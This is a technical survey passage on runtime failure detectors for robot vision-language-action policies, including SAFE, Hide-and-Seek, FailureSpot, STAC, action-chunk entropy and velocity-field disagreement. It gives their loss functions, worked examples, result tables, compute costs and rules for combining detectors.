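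Supervised detectors learn from two kinds of label. An *outcome label* records whether the rollout succeeded or failed. An *input label* records whether the observation was normal or perturbed, for example by blur or a moved camera. The two labels don't match when a policy succeeds despite a perturbation or fails without one.

| Rollout | Outcome label | Input label |
|---|---|---|
| Usual camera, nut reaches the peg | Success | Normal |
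| Usual camera, nut slips | Failure | Normal |
| Moved camera, nut reaches the peg | Success | Perturbed |
| Moved camera, nut slips | Failure | Perturbed |

A classifier trained on outcome labels learns to ignore the moved camera unless it makes failure more likely, whereas one trained on input labels learns to recognize the moved camera regardless of what happens to the nut. If it learned the input labels perfectly, it would behave like the camera alarm in the Toolhang example, whose balanced accuracy was about 0.63. Input labels are easier to produce because a program can blur stored images and label them automatically, while an outcome label requires a complete rollout and a person or simulator to judge it.

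Researchers sometimes confuse labels that mark inputs as in-distribution or out-of-distribution (OOD) with labels that record success or failure. Bhardwaj and colleagues write that supervised detectors train on labelled in-distribution and OOD data, and they give SAFE as an example, although SAFE's labels record success and failure. If a supervised detector trained on input labels does badly in a comparison, the result is little evidence about how well detectors trained on outcomes work.

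### From one task to many

Earlier supervised monitors often learned from robots working under human oversight. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, combined a failure classifier with a model that predicts the results of the robot's actions, so that the monitor could anticipate failures. They trained both on data from human-robot teams and kept updating them during deployment. When a person takes over, that moment can be labelled as risky without letting the robot fail. Their system's success rates were 23% higher than those of the comparison methods in simulation and 40% higher on physical hardware.

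According to *SAFE*, earlier supervised detectors typically needed separate training and calibration for each task. This is impractical for a VLA that receives new instructions all the time, so SAFE uses one classifier for all tasks.

The idea came from the final-layer embeddings of π0-FAST, a VLA that predicts action chunks as compressed tokens. The researchers ran it on LIBERO-10 and plotted the embeddings in two dimensions with t-SNE, which keeps similar points close together and uses no outcome labels. Embeddings from failing rollouts of different tasks gathered in one region, which the researchers call the "failure zone". In one rollout, the embeddings stayed outside this region while the robot carried a pot and entered it after the robot dropped the pot.

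The appendix to *SAFE* shows that this pattern does not always hold. When π0-FAST failed on LIBERO, its actions usually became unstable and the arm moved out of the camera's view. The shared region may therefore reflect one common way of failing rather than a general representation of failure. OpenVLA, a VLA that outputs one action at a time, tended to freeze or shake in various positions, and its failures formed small, scattered clusters. On a physical robot with more varied tasks, the plots showed no clear separation, though a classifier may still find a boundary that is not visible in two dimensions.

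### How SAFE computes its score

*SAFE* presents two versions of the classifier. The first uses a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small feed-forward network $g$ that looks at one embedding at a time. A sigmoid function $\sigma$ converts its output to a number between 0 and 1, and the detector adds these numbers up:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} \sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

Here $e_\tau$ is the policy's embedding at step $\tau$. Let $y_i$ be 1 if rollout $i$ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Training minimizes

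$$L_{\text{MLP}} = \sum_i \Big[\, y_i \sum_t (t - s_t) + (1-y_i) \sum_t s_t \Big].$$

Each step adds at most 1, so the score cannot exceed $t$. The first term pushes the score of a failed rollout towards $t$, and the second pushes the score of a successful one towards 0.

The second version uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries information from one step to the next. Its score is $s_t = \sigma(\text{LSTM}(e_{1:t}))$, which stays between 0 and 1, and it trains with binary cross-entropy:

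$$L_{\text{LSTM}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \big[\, y_i \log s_t + (1-y_i)\log(1-s_t) \big].$$

(*SAFE* omits the minus sign, but minimizing the loss requires it.) Both versions give extra weight to the rarer outcome. They train in less than a minute and add less than a millisecond to each prediction by the policy.

SAFE sets a time-varying threshold with a conformal band based on successful rollouts of the seen tasks. The MLP needs such a threshold because its score is a running total, which grows even during a healthy rollout. If a healthy rollout adds 0.1 per step and a failing one adds 0.6, the failing rollout reaches 6 after 10 steps and the healthy one after 60. A constant threshold low enough to catch the failure by step 10 would also flag the healthy rollout by step 60.

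Now let the threshold be $0.1t + 2$. The healthy score stays 2 below it. The failing score crosses it at step 5, when the score is 3.0 and the threshold is 2.5. If the rollout is healthy for 40 steps and then starts to fail, the alarm comes at step 45, again after five steps of failure.

This works only if successful rollouts of a new task accumulate score at the same pace as those of the old tasks. If they add 0.15 per step, they cross the threshold soon after step 40. *SAFE* tested its bands on unseen tasks in five settings. The true negative rate stayed close to the intended level in two and fell below it in three.

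### SAFE's results

The table gives SAFE's AUROC in each setting. The third policy, π0, generates action chunks by flow matching, and the SimplerEnv tests used a reproduction of it.

| Policy and tasks | MLP, seen | MLP, unseen | LSTM, seen | LSTM, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.727 | 0.735 | 0.702 | 0.725 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO-10 | 0.901 | 0.804 | 0.930 | 0.845 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.735 | 0.733 | 0.770 | 0.711 |
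| π0 reproduction, SimplerEnv | 0.895 | 0.848 | 0.889 | 0.801 |
| Average in simulation | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.823 | 0.770 |
| π0-FAST, physical robot | 0.868 | 0.642 | 0.773 | 0.587 |

In simulation, the MLP's average on unseen tasks was about 0.04 higher than that of the best competing method, which used distances between embeddings. This lead is small given that the MLP's standard deviation across task splits ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 on unseen tasks, and each simulated result came from only three splits.

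The physical tests covered 13 tasks on a Franka arm, such as closing a drawer, unfolding a cloth and putting a lid on a pot. The researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task and held out three tasks at a time. The MLP's AUROC fell from 0.868 on seen tasks to 0.642 on unseen ones. The MLP was still the best of the methods tested, but at that AUROC it ranked a failure below a success more than a third of the time.

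The equal numbers of successes and failures in the physical tests help to rule out the possibility that SAFE had merely learned which tasks are hard. On LIBERO, the MLP version flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures after the first step. The robot had done almost nothing by then, so the signal must have come from the instruction, the starting scene or the policy's first response to them. Such an early alarm is valuable if it identifies a start that is likely to go wrong, but a detector that had merely learned which tasks are hard would also raise alarms at the first step. In the SimplerEnv tests, the policy's success rate ranged from 40% to 88% depending on the task, so recognizing the task could help to predict the outcome. It could not help in the physical tests, where every task failed equally often. SAFE's high AUROC on seen tasks there suggests that it had learned something about the rollouts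 themselves, though much of what it learned did not transfer to new tasks.

The classifier is also specific to its policy. *Tri-Info* (2026), which presents a competing detector, notes that embedding-based methods need retraining for a policy with a different architecture. If the new policy's embeddings have a different number of dimensions, the old detector cannot take them as input.

### One label for a whole rollout

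SAFE needs only one label per rollout, which keeps annotation effort low, but it applies that label to every step. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly, carries it to a bowl and drops it beside the bowl, the correct grasp counts as a failure during training just as much as the drop does.

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* estimates how many steps this affects. In failed LIBERO-10 rollouts, the failure began on average 40% of the way through with OpenVLA and 48% with π0, so close to half of the steps labelled as failure came before anything had visibly gone wrong. GPT-5.2, a multimodal model, marked the start of each failure from video. Four researchers checked 76 of the rollouts and agreed with it in 91% of their ratings. Relabelling the earlier steps as successes made the two groups of embeddings separate much more clearly.

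The MLP's loss gives these doubtful labels particular weight. Let $p_\tau$ be the network's output at step $\tau$. Because this output enters the running total at every later step, the loss for a failed rollout of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (t - s_t) = \sum_{\tau=1}^{T} (T - \tau + 1)(1 - p_\tau).$$

SAFE's loss weights individual outputs most heavily at the start of a rollout, where the labels are least reliable. In a rollout of 100 steps, the first output counts 100 times as much as the last. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* describes the loss as treating later steps as more indicative of failure. That description fits the target for the running total, which grows with time, but not the weight on individual outputs.

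An early failure label on a good grasp is wrong if the alarm should mean that the robot is failing now, but correct if it should mean that the rollout will eventually fail. When a grasp looks the same in successful and failed rollouts, the best possible score is the share of those rollouts that go on to fail. Training with cross-entropy teaches a network to estimate this share, adjusted for the extra weight on the rarer outcome.

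*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* presents VLA-TuG, a detector that uses only the steps before the failure when it trains on a failed rollout. The researchers argue that a classifier trained on later steps learns what a dropped object looks like instead of what comes before the drop. They compared this approach with labelling every step, only a short window before the failure, or that window and everything after it. At the same false-alarm rate, training on the steps before the failure improved early detection by up to 30% over the strongest learned baseline.

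*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) takes a middle course by labelling steps according to how close they are to the failure. Suppose an object falls at step 100 and the warning window is 10 steps. Steps 90 to 100 count as failure, steps before 70 count as normal, and training omits the steps in between because their status is unclear. The failure time comes from events that the simulator logs, such as a drop or stalled progress, so nobody has to watch the videos. Omitting the unclear steps does not correct errors in the failure time.

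### Hide-and-Seek

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* keeps the single label per rollout but does not apply it to each step. Its detector, an LSTM with scores between 0 and 1, learns by comparing rollouts. The first loss takes a failed rollout $f$ and a successful rollout $g$ and compares their highest scores:

$$L_{\text{inter}} = \max\Big(0,\; m_r - \max_t s_t^{f} + \max_t s_t^{g}\Big).$$

The loss falls to zero only when the failed rollout's peak score exceeds the successful rollout's peak score by at least the margin $m_r$. The network can learn which step of the failed rollout to score highly, so a good grasp in that rollout can keep a low score. In the successful rollout, the loss lowers the score of the step that looks most like a failure, such as a brief hesitation.

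The second loss shapes the scores within a failed rollout. It finds the sharpest rise from one step to the next, treats this as the start of the failure, and compares the average scores on either side:

$$L_{\text{intra}} = \max\Big(0,\; m_o - \bar{s}_{\text{after}} + \bar{s}_{\text{before}}\Big).$$

Suppose the scores in a failed rollout are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, and a successful rollout peaks at 0.3. With $m_r = 1$, the first loss is $1 - 0.9 + 0.3 = 0.4$, so training continues to push the two peaks apart. The failed rollout's scores rise most sharply at the fourth one. They average 0.85 from there on and about 0.13 before it, so with $m_o = 0.2$ the second loss is zero.

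The sharpest rise means little early in training, so the researchers use only the first loss for the initial 50 passes through the data. After that, the rise is a good estimate of when the failure began. With OpenVLA, it came on average 42% of the way through a failed rollout, compared with 40% for the annotated start. Replacing the estimate with the annotated times barely changed balanced accuracy on unseen tasks (0.836 against 0.834).

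The table compares balanced accuracy on unseen tasks with that of SAFE's MLP version, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates of 15%, 20% and 25%. The last three rows use the policy π0.5, a successor to π0.

| Policy and tasks | SAFE, MLP | Hide-and-Seek |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-10 | 0.775 | 0.834 |
| π0, LIBERO-10 | 0.801 | 0.892 |
| π0.5, VLABench | 0.641 | 0.713 |
| π0.5, physical robot with cubes | 0.797 | 0.914 |
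| π0.5, physical robot with kitchen objects | 0.878 | 0.972 |

In the physical tests, each split held out one task with 40 rollouts, and the figures average three random splits, so the exact differences are uncertain. On the seen cube tasks, SAFE did slightly better (0.992 against 0.966). A separate test gives more direct evidence about the labels. The researchers gave every step its rollout's label and changed nothing else, and balanced accuracy on LIBERO-10 was about 19 percentage points lower for both policies.

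Hide-and-Seek's alarms also came closer to the start of the failure. Among the failures it caught on LIBERO-10, the average alarm came 2% to 8% of the rollout's length before the annotated start. On unseen tasks with OpenVLA, the average alarm from SAFE's MLP version came 27% of a rollout too late. The researchers also used Hide-and-Seek's failure score to guide π0. They had π0 propose several action chunks at each step and executed the one with the lowest score, which raised its success rate from 83.4% to 87.4%.

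### FailureSpot

Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *FailureSpot*, ask people to mark failure times, but only in a small number of rollouts. Their detector first learns from rough labels that a program computes from the policy's action chunks. If the robot executes $K$ actions before it predicts again, the previous chunk and the current one overlap in time. The first signal measures how much they disagree over $M$ overlapping actions:

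$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \big\lVert a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{\,j} \big\rVert_2.$$

Here $a_t^{\,j}$ is the $j$-th action in the chunk predicted at step $t$. The other signals are the average size of all actions in the chunk and the average size of those the robot executes. The program adds a smoothed version of each signal, takes a weighted sum and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. The detector then learns to predict this number from the policy's embeddings.

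Next, the researchers find the rollouts where the detector is least certain. They measure uncertainty by the entropy of the detector's output, which is highest when the output is 0.5, and average it over each rollout. A person then reviews the most uncertain 15% of rollouts and marks where the robot leaves the task and where it recovers, if it does. A successful rollout can therefore contain steps labelled as failure, which isn't possible with a single outcome label for the whole rollout.

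The researchers trained on three LIBERO-10 tasks and tested on the other seven. This split is harder than SAFE's, which used seven tasks for training and held out three. The table gives AUROC on the unseen tasks for the better of the MLP and LSTM versions of each method.

| Policy | Steps, SAFE | Steps, FailureSpot | Rollouts, SAFE | Rollouts, FailureSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.677 | 0.818 |
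| π0-FAST | 0.819 | 0.858 | 0.734 | 0.826 |
| OpenVLA | 0.677 | 0.665 | 0.572 | 0.561 |

The gains are large for π0 and absent for OpenVLA, where both methods are close to chance on whole rollouts. Ma and colleagues suggest that detection works poorly on OpenVLA because it predicts one action at a time, which leaves no overlap between chunks to compare.

The rough labels work poorly on their own but are useful for pretraining. With π0, an MLP trained only on them had an AUROC of 0.307 for steps on unseen tasks, so it usually scored failing steps below normal ones. This is probably because larger actions raise the rough label, and a stuck arm makes very small actions. After further training on the marked rollouts, the same network reached 0.905. Pretraining on outcome labels for whole rollouts instead gave 0.801, and training on the same number of marked rollouts without pretraining gave 0.618.

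### Limiting missed failures and naming them

Labelled failures are also useful for calibration, because they make it possible to limit missed failures as well as false alarms. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* uses both kinds of rollout to choose a threshold $h$ such that

$$P\big(\text{FPR}(h) \le \alpha \ \text{ and } \ \text{TPR}_{\text{early}}(h) \ge \beta\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

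FPR is the share of successful rollouts that trigger an alarm, and $\text{TPR}_{\text{early}}$ is the share of failures that the detector flags by the time they begin. The engineer chooses both limits and the permitted risk $\delta$ that the threshold breaks either one. On familiar tasks, both limits held in every run for which the method certified a threshold, compared with 57% to 71% of runs for the baselines. On unseen tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of certified runs, compared with at most 21% for the baselines. The guarantee is much weaker on unseen tasks because it depends on new rollouts resembling the calibration rollouts.

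Annotators can also record what went wrong. VLA-TuG learns to classify failures into ten kinds, such as a failed grasp or a lack of progress, so that a recovery program can respond to the specific problem. On unseen tasks, its top three predictions included the correct kind up to 44% more often than those of a baseline that relied on the most common kinds.

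## The case for monitoring the policy's actions

A new tablecloth raises a density-based detector's score whether or not the policy can still place the nut. The policy's planned movements may be more informative. The plans should change little if the cloth makes no difference to the task, but they may jump from one prediction to the next or scatter in many directions if it disrupts the policy. The argument for monitoring actions is that success depends on whether the policy has learned what to do in the present situation, and that its output contains evidence of this. Engineers can set the threshold from successful rollouts alone, so no one has to label failures.

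FailureSpot used disagreement between successive action chunks only as a rough label for pretraining another detector. The methods below use such signals directly as failure scores. They all assume that a policy produces unstable or uncertain plans when it is failing, but not when it is succeeding.

### Comparing one plan with the next

If a policy predicts 16 actions and executes 8, the last 8 actions of the old chunk cover the same moments as the first 8 of the new one. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a score called STAC (statistical temporal action consistency) on this overlap in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*. A plan for the next second implicitly depends on a prediction of how the scene will develop. The next plan should agree with the last one if that prediction holds, but it probably won't if, for example, a nut slips.

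Comparing a single old chunk with a single new one can mislead, because these policies choose at random among good options. If the demonstrations pass an obstacle on both sides, the policy may sample a left-hand route now and a right-hand route a moment later. STAC therefore samples many chunks at each step and compares the two sets. Let $a$ and $a'$ be overlapping action sequences sampled at the previous step, and $b$ and $b'$ sequences sampled at the current one. One version of the score uses the maximum mean discrepancy,

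$$D_t = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)], \qquad k(x,y) = e^{-\lVert x-y\rVert^2/\beta},$$

where $k$ is close to 1 for similar sequences and close to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose that two routes on the same side have a similarity of 1 and two routes on opposite sides have a similarity of 0. If the old and new samples are both split evenly between left and right, $D_t = 0.5 + 0.5 - 1 = 0$. If every old sample goes left and every new one goes right, $D_t = 1 + 1 - 0 = 2$. If the old samples are split evenly and the new ones all go left, $D_t = 0.5 + 1 - 1 = 0.5$, even though the policy has only settled on a route. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) criticize STAC in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* for giving high scores when a policy makes such a choice.

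STAC adds up $D_t$ over the rollout and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful rollouts. As with any running total, failed attempts that last until the time limit have more chance to cross the threshold.

*VLA-FAIL* avoids extra sampling by comparing only the chunks that the policy has already generated. Let $a_{t,d}^{\,j}$ be the hand's position along axis $d$ in the $j$-th action of the chunk predicted at step $t$. If the robot executes $K$ actions between predictions and $M$ actions overlap, the score is

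$$c_t = \frac{1}{3M}\sum_{d=1}^{3}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{\big|a_{t-1,d}^{K+j} - a_{t,d}^{\,j}\big|}{v_{t,d}}.$$

The divisor $v_{t,d}$ is the range of positions the new plan covers along that axis during the overlap. It has a lower limit so that a nearly stationary arm does not produce huge scores. *VLA-FAIL* calls this normalizing by velocity. A mismatch of 2 mm contributes 0.02 while the hand travels 100 mm towards the peg, but 0.5 while it moves 4 mm to insert the nut. On one part of LIBERO-Plus, the normalization reduced a combined measure of late and mistaken alarms from 0.38 to 0.28.

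Because a healthy policy sometimes changes its plan, the detector smooths the score:

$$s_t = 0.9\,s_{t-1} + 0.1\,c_t.$$

A single disagreement of size 1 therefore raises the score by only 0.1. The drawback is delay, since a constant disagreement of 1 takes seven predictions to raise the score from 0 to above 0.5.

Both scores need overlapping chunks, so they can't be used with OpenVLA in its usual form or with any policy that executes each chunk fully before predicting the next.

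### The spread of sampled plans

Action-chunk entropy (ACE), which Römer and colleagues introduced in the same 2025 paper, evaluates the policy at a single moment. The detector samples a batch of action chunks for the current observation and computes their entropy, which measures how many distinct options the samples cover, regardless of the distance between them. Variance would be a poor substitute because it is high when a policy has two good routes around an obstacle, even if the policy has learned both precisely.

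The detector divides the space of actions into cells and finds the share $P_j(b)$ of samples whose $j$-th action falls in cell $b$. For chunks of $H$ actions, the score is

$$s_{\text{ACE}} = \sum_{j=1}^{H}\Big(-\sum_b P_j(b)\log_2 P_j(b)\Big).$$

If 32 samples split evenly between a cell on the left of an obstacle and a cell on the right, 20 cm apart, the entropy of that action is 1 bit. If they spread evenly over eight neighbouring cells, the entropy is 3 bits, even though the positions are much closer together and so have a lower variance. Treating each future action separately keeps the number of cells manageable. In a joint grid over the whole chunk, the number of cells would grow exponentially with $H$, and 32 samples could not fill them.

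The result depends on cell size. In later tests, some of the same researchers set the cell width to 3% of the current samples' range along each axis, which worked better than fixed cells. Under this rule, 32 plans scattered over 1 mm can score as high as 32 plans scattered over 10 cm.

### Two copies of the same policy

Plans can scatter because the demonstrations varied, in which case the policy should reproduce the variety, or because the policy was trained on too little data to determine what to do. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. Entropy measures both kinds together, although only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more training data.

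Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, separate the two by training the policy more than once. Let $x$ be an action chunk, $y$ the current observation and instruction, and $\theta$ the weights that one training run produced. Their target is

$$I = H\big[p(x \mid y)\big] - \mathbb{E}_\theta\, H\big[p(x \mid y, \theta)\big],$$

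where $H$ now stands for entropy and $p(x \mid y)$ is the average of the models' predictions. The first term is the total uncertainty, and the second is the uncertainty that each model has on its own.

Suppose two models can each pass an obstacle on the left or the right. If each model goes left half the time and right half the time, the total entropy is 1 bit and each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so $I = 0$. If one model always goes left and the other always goes right, the total entropy is still 1 bit but each model's own entropy is 0, so $I = 1$. ACE, applied to a single model, gives 1 bit in the first case, which is harmless, and 0 in the second, which is worrying.

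The target $I$ also equals the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between each model and the average of all of them. With $N$ models, the average over pairs gives an upper bound:

$$I \;\lesssim\; \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i,j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p^i \,\Vert\, p^j\big).$$

Computing these divergences from likelihoods would require the same computationally intensive integral that made the lopO score impractical. Römer and colleagues (2026) avoided this integral for flow-matching policies, which turn random noise into an action chunk by following a learned velocity $u_s$ from $s=0$ to $s=1$. (logpZO works in the opposite direction, turning an observation into noise.) The derivation has four steps.

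1. Both models start from the same Gaussian noise, so their divergence is zero at $s = 0$. The final divergence is therefore the integral of its rate of change along the flow.
2. The velocities determine how each distribution changes. Conservation of probability and integration by parts give the rate as
$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_s^1}\big[(u_s^1 - u_s^2)^\top(\nabla\log p_s^1 - \nabla\log p_s^2)\big].$$
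3. When training uses straight paths between noise and data, each gradient follows from the velocity: $\nabla \log p_s(x) = (s\,u_s(x) - x)/(1-s)$. Subtracting one model's gradient from the other's cancels $x$ and leaves $\frac{s}{1-s}(u_s^1 - u_s^2)$.
4. Substituting this into step 2 gives
$$D_{\text{KL}}(p^1 \Vert p^2) = \int_0^1 \frac{s}{1-s}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_s\sim p_s^1}\big\lVert u_s^1(x_s,y) - u_s^2(x_s,y)\big\rVert^2\,ds.$$

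The comparison now needs only the two velocities at the same points. For two one-dimensional Gaussian distributions with means $\Delta$ apart and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the integral gives $\Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which matches the standard result. If two models' predicted positions have means 2 cm apart and a standard deviation of 1 cm, the divergence is 2. If the standard deviation is 4 cm, the divergence is 0.125, because a 2 cm difference matters less where the policy's movements vary widely.

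The resulting score is *velocity-field disagreement* (VFD). At runtime, the detector follows the acting policy's flow and evaluates a second model at a few of the same points:

$$s_{\text{VFD}} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_{k}\frac{s_k}{1-s_k}\,\Delta s_k\,\big\lVert v^1_{s_k}(x^b_{s_k},y) - v^2_{s_k}(x^b_{s_k},y)\big\rVert^2.$$

Here $v^1$ and $v^2$ are the learned velocities, $B$ is the number of action chunks and $\Delta s_k$ is the spacing between the chosen flow times. The weight $s/(1-s)$ emphasizes late flow times, when little noise remains in the chunk. It grows without limit as $s$ approaches 1, but the detector stops before $s$ reaches 1.

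The formula for the divergence is exact only for ideal velocities, and the bound can be loose. With two equally weighted models, $I$ cannot exceed $\ln 2$, or 1 bit, while the pairwise divergence has no upper limit. VFD is therefore better for ranking situations than for measuring a quantity in bits. It also depends on the models making different mistakes. Two networks trained on the same demonstrations can agree on the wrong action where those demonstrations have a gap.

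Römer and colleagues (2026) checked whether VFD tracks competence by computing it at the start of the LIBERO-10 tasks and comparing it with the policy's success rate on each task. They measured the relationship on a scale where 1 means that success falls steadily as the score rises. VFD reached 0.71, 0.53 and 0.44 for three policies, and ACE reached 0.31, 0.14 and −0.29. The negative value means that higher entropy tended to accompany higher success for the third policy. VFD also helped to choose which new demonstrations to collect. With 150 new demonstrations on a physical robot, the policy's average success rate was 47%, compared with 39% for the best alternative selection method, as one would expect if VFD measures a lack of data.

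### How the scores performed

In 2024, Agia and colleagues tested STAC on Push-T, a simulated task in which the policy pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. When they changed the block's size and proportions, STAC was the only method with a balanced accuracy above 90%. On the box-closing task described earlier, where three embedding-based detectors flagged every rollout with unfamiliar boxes, STAC detected 99% of the failures with such boxes and left 93% of the successes unflagged. It was only slightly better than other action-based scores on this task. Over familiar and unfamiliar boxes together, its plain accuracy was 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a score based on the policy's own training loss.

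STAC scored much lower in later tests. Römer and colleagues (2026) compared action monitors in three settings, with thresholds set at the 90th percentile of the highest scores in successful rollouts. The Push-T test used 200 rollouts per policy with no change to the scene, and the policy succeeded in only 20%. The LIBERO-Plus test used 1,800 rollouts. In the physical test, a Franka arm handled bowls, a toy brick and a drawer in 152 rollouts, with unfamiliar objects such as fruit in the background. The table gives balanced accuracy, followed by the true positive and true negative rates.

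| Test | STAC | ACE | VFD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 0.55 (0.13, 0.97) | 0.55 (0.23, 0.86) | 0.64 (0.38, 0.89) |
| LIBERO-Plus | 0.70 (0.65, 0.75) | 0.75 (0.75, 0.75) | 0.79 (0.92, 0.66) |
| Physical robot | 0.43 (0.04, 0.83) | 0.54 (0.22, 0.85) | 0.73 (0.60, 0.87) |

Several differences between the two tests could explain why STAC fell from above 0.90 to 0.55 on Push-T. The later test used a different policy, trained on only 50 demonstrations. It sampled 128 chunks per step, where Agia and colleagues sampled 256, and its description of STAC doesn't mention the running sum. The earlier test also included unfamiliar blocks, which may have produced more erratic failures.

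VFD did best in all three settings, but its performance varied by task. On the physical robot, it caught 86% of failures at putting a bowl on a plate, 64% at stacking bowls and 30% at putting the brick in the drawer. When it did catch a failure, the alarm also came late, on average about halfway through the time of the longest rollout.

*VLA-FAIL* compared its consistency score with STAC and ACE on two VLAs, π0.5 and the smaller X-VLA. The tests covered six physical tasks, with about 80 rollouts per policy and task, and LIBERO-Plus. Detectors are scored by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarizes the share of alarms that are correct as the detector catches more failures. The chance level equals the share of rollouts that fail, so the figures are comparable within a row but not between rows. The physical results are averages over the six tasks.

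| Policy and test | STAC | ACE | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA, physical | 0.48 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| π0.5, physical | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| X-VLA, LIBERO-Plus | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| π0.5, LIBERO-Plus | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

For X-VLA, STAC was the worst of the three on physical tasks and almost perfect in simulation. For π0.5, it beat ACE on physical tasks and was the worst in simulation. An engineer therefore could not safely predict from STAC's results on one policy how well it would work on another.

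The consistency score was more dependable, which is surprising because Agia and colleagues had found that STAC needed to compare whole distributions. On Push-T, a version that used a simple minimum distance did worse than the other baselines. *VLA-FAIL* suggests that its score avoids false alarms when a policy chooses between routes because it compares each new plan only with the one the robot was following. Its heavy smoothing probably helps too. The comparison may also understate STAC's performance, since STAC had only 32 samples per step. Agia and colleagues used 32 on their simpler simulated tasks but 256 on the two tasks with more varied options.

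### Confident mistakes

A policy can make the wrong movement smoothly, as when the arm in Bhardwaj and colleagues' test reached for the wrong fruit. Successive plans for such a movement are consistent, and the samples may lie close together, so neither consistency nor entropy reveals the failure. The same is true when the arm is stationary and the policy keeps predicting no movement.

Agia and colleagues tested this weakness by changing the scenes in two simulated tasks so that the policy mostly failed in a consistent way, for example by stalling or drifting off course. STAC caught 44% of these failures. *VLA-FAIL* acknowledges that its detector can miss a robot that stops confidently or ignores an instruction, even with an additional check on the policy's features.

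VFD might catch some of these cases, because two models can each be certain and still disagree. The evidence for this is indirect. As Römer and colleagues (2026) reworded the instructions more heavily, VFD tracked the decline in success better than the other scores. But they left reworded instructions out of their failure-detection tests because the policy succeeded in only 6% of those rollouts, too few for a balanced comparison.

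### What monitoring costs

Sampling hundreds of chunks at every step is slow, so Xu and colleagues left STAC out of their physical tests. *VLA-FAIL* used 32 samples per step, but STAC and ACE were still too slow to run live, so it evaluated them only on recorded rollouts. The paper's own detector, including the check on features, increased the time per prediction from 136 to 139 milliseconds for X-VLA and from 77 to 78 milliseconds for π0.5.

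VFD requires training a second model and keeping it in memory on the robot's computer. Römer and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy is lost on the physical tasks by versions that need fewer computing resources. The policy alone took 170 milliseconds to generate a chunk of actions.

| Models compared | Flow times | Chunks | Balanced accuracy | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four trained models | 4 | 8 | 0.78 | 251 ms |
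| Two trained models | 4 | 8 | 0.73 | 89 ms |
| Two trained models | 1 | 8 | 0.72 | 49 ms |
| Two trained models | 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 32 ms |
| Policy and a noisy copy | 1 | 1 | 0.68 | 29 ms |

The last version avoids training a second model by adding random noise to a copy of the policy's weights. At the same settings, this lowered balanced accuracy from 70% to 68%. It saves training time but hardly any at runtime, because the robot still has to run the copy. The 68% comes from the best part of a search over noise levels, and too much noise in the vision-language model reduced balanced accuracy to below 46%.

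### Combining detectors

Action monitors miss smooth mistakes, so researchers often pair them with another kind of detector. The pair can raise an alarm if *either* detector fires or only if *both* do. Suppose detector A has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a true negative rate of 0.7, detector B has 0.8 for both, and their errors are independent. The "either" rule misses a failure only when both detectors miss it, so its true positive rate is $1 - 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.98$. Its true negative rate is $0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.56$, because it avoids a false alarm only when neither detector fires. The "both" rule has a true positive rate of $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and a true negative rate of $1 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.94$.

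| Rule | TPR | TNR | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| B alone | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Either | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Both | 0.72 | 0.94 | 0.83 |

The balanced accuracies of the two rules add up to 1.60, the same as those of A and B. The two sums are equal even if the detectors' errors are not independent, as long as the thresholds stay fixed and "both" means that each detector fires at some point in the rollout. If one rule's balanced accuracy is above the average of A and B, the other's is therefore below it by the same amount.

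The choice also depends on how common failures are. If a policy fails in 20 of 1,000 rollouts, the "either" rule produces about 20 correct alarms and 431 false ones, and the "both" rule produces about 14 correct alarms and 59 false ones. The "either" rule catches five or six more failures but raises over 370 more false alarms. That may be worthwhile if a failure could injure someone, but not if the robot would only drop a spoon.

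Real detectors seldom make independent errors. Without independence, the "either" rule could catch from 90% to 100% of failures in this example, and the "both" rule from 70% to 80%. The "either" rule works best when the detectors miss different failures, and the "both" rule when they raise false alarms on different successful runs.

#### Sentinel

Agia and colleagues designed Sentinel to raise an alarm when either of its two detectors does. STAC checks for erratic movement, and a vision-language model checks the video for a lack of progress. When GPT-4o was used, it took 14 seconds on average to answer, but a delay matters less when a robot has stalled than when it is moving erratically. In the tests with consistent failures, adding the vision-language model raised the share of failures caught from 44% to 93% and the false-alarm rate by 7 percentage points.

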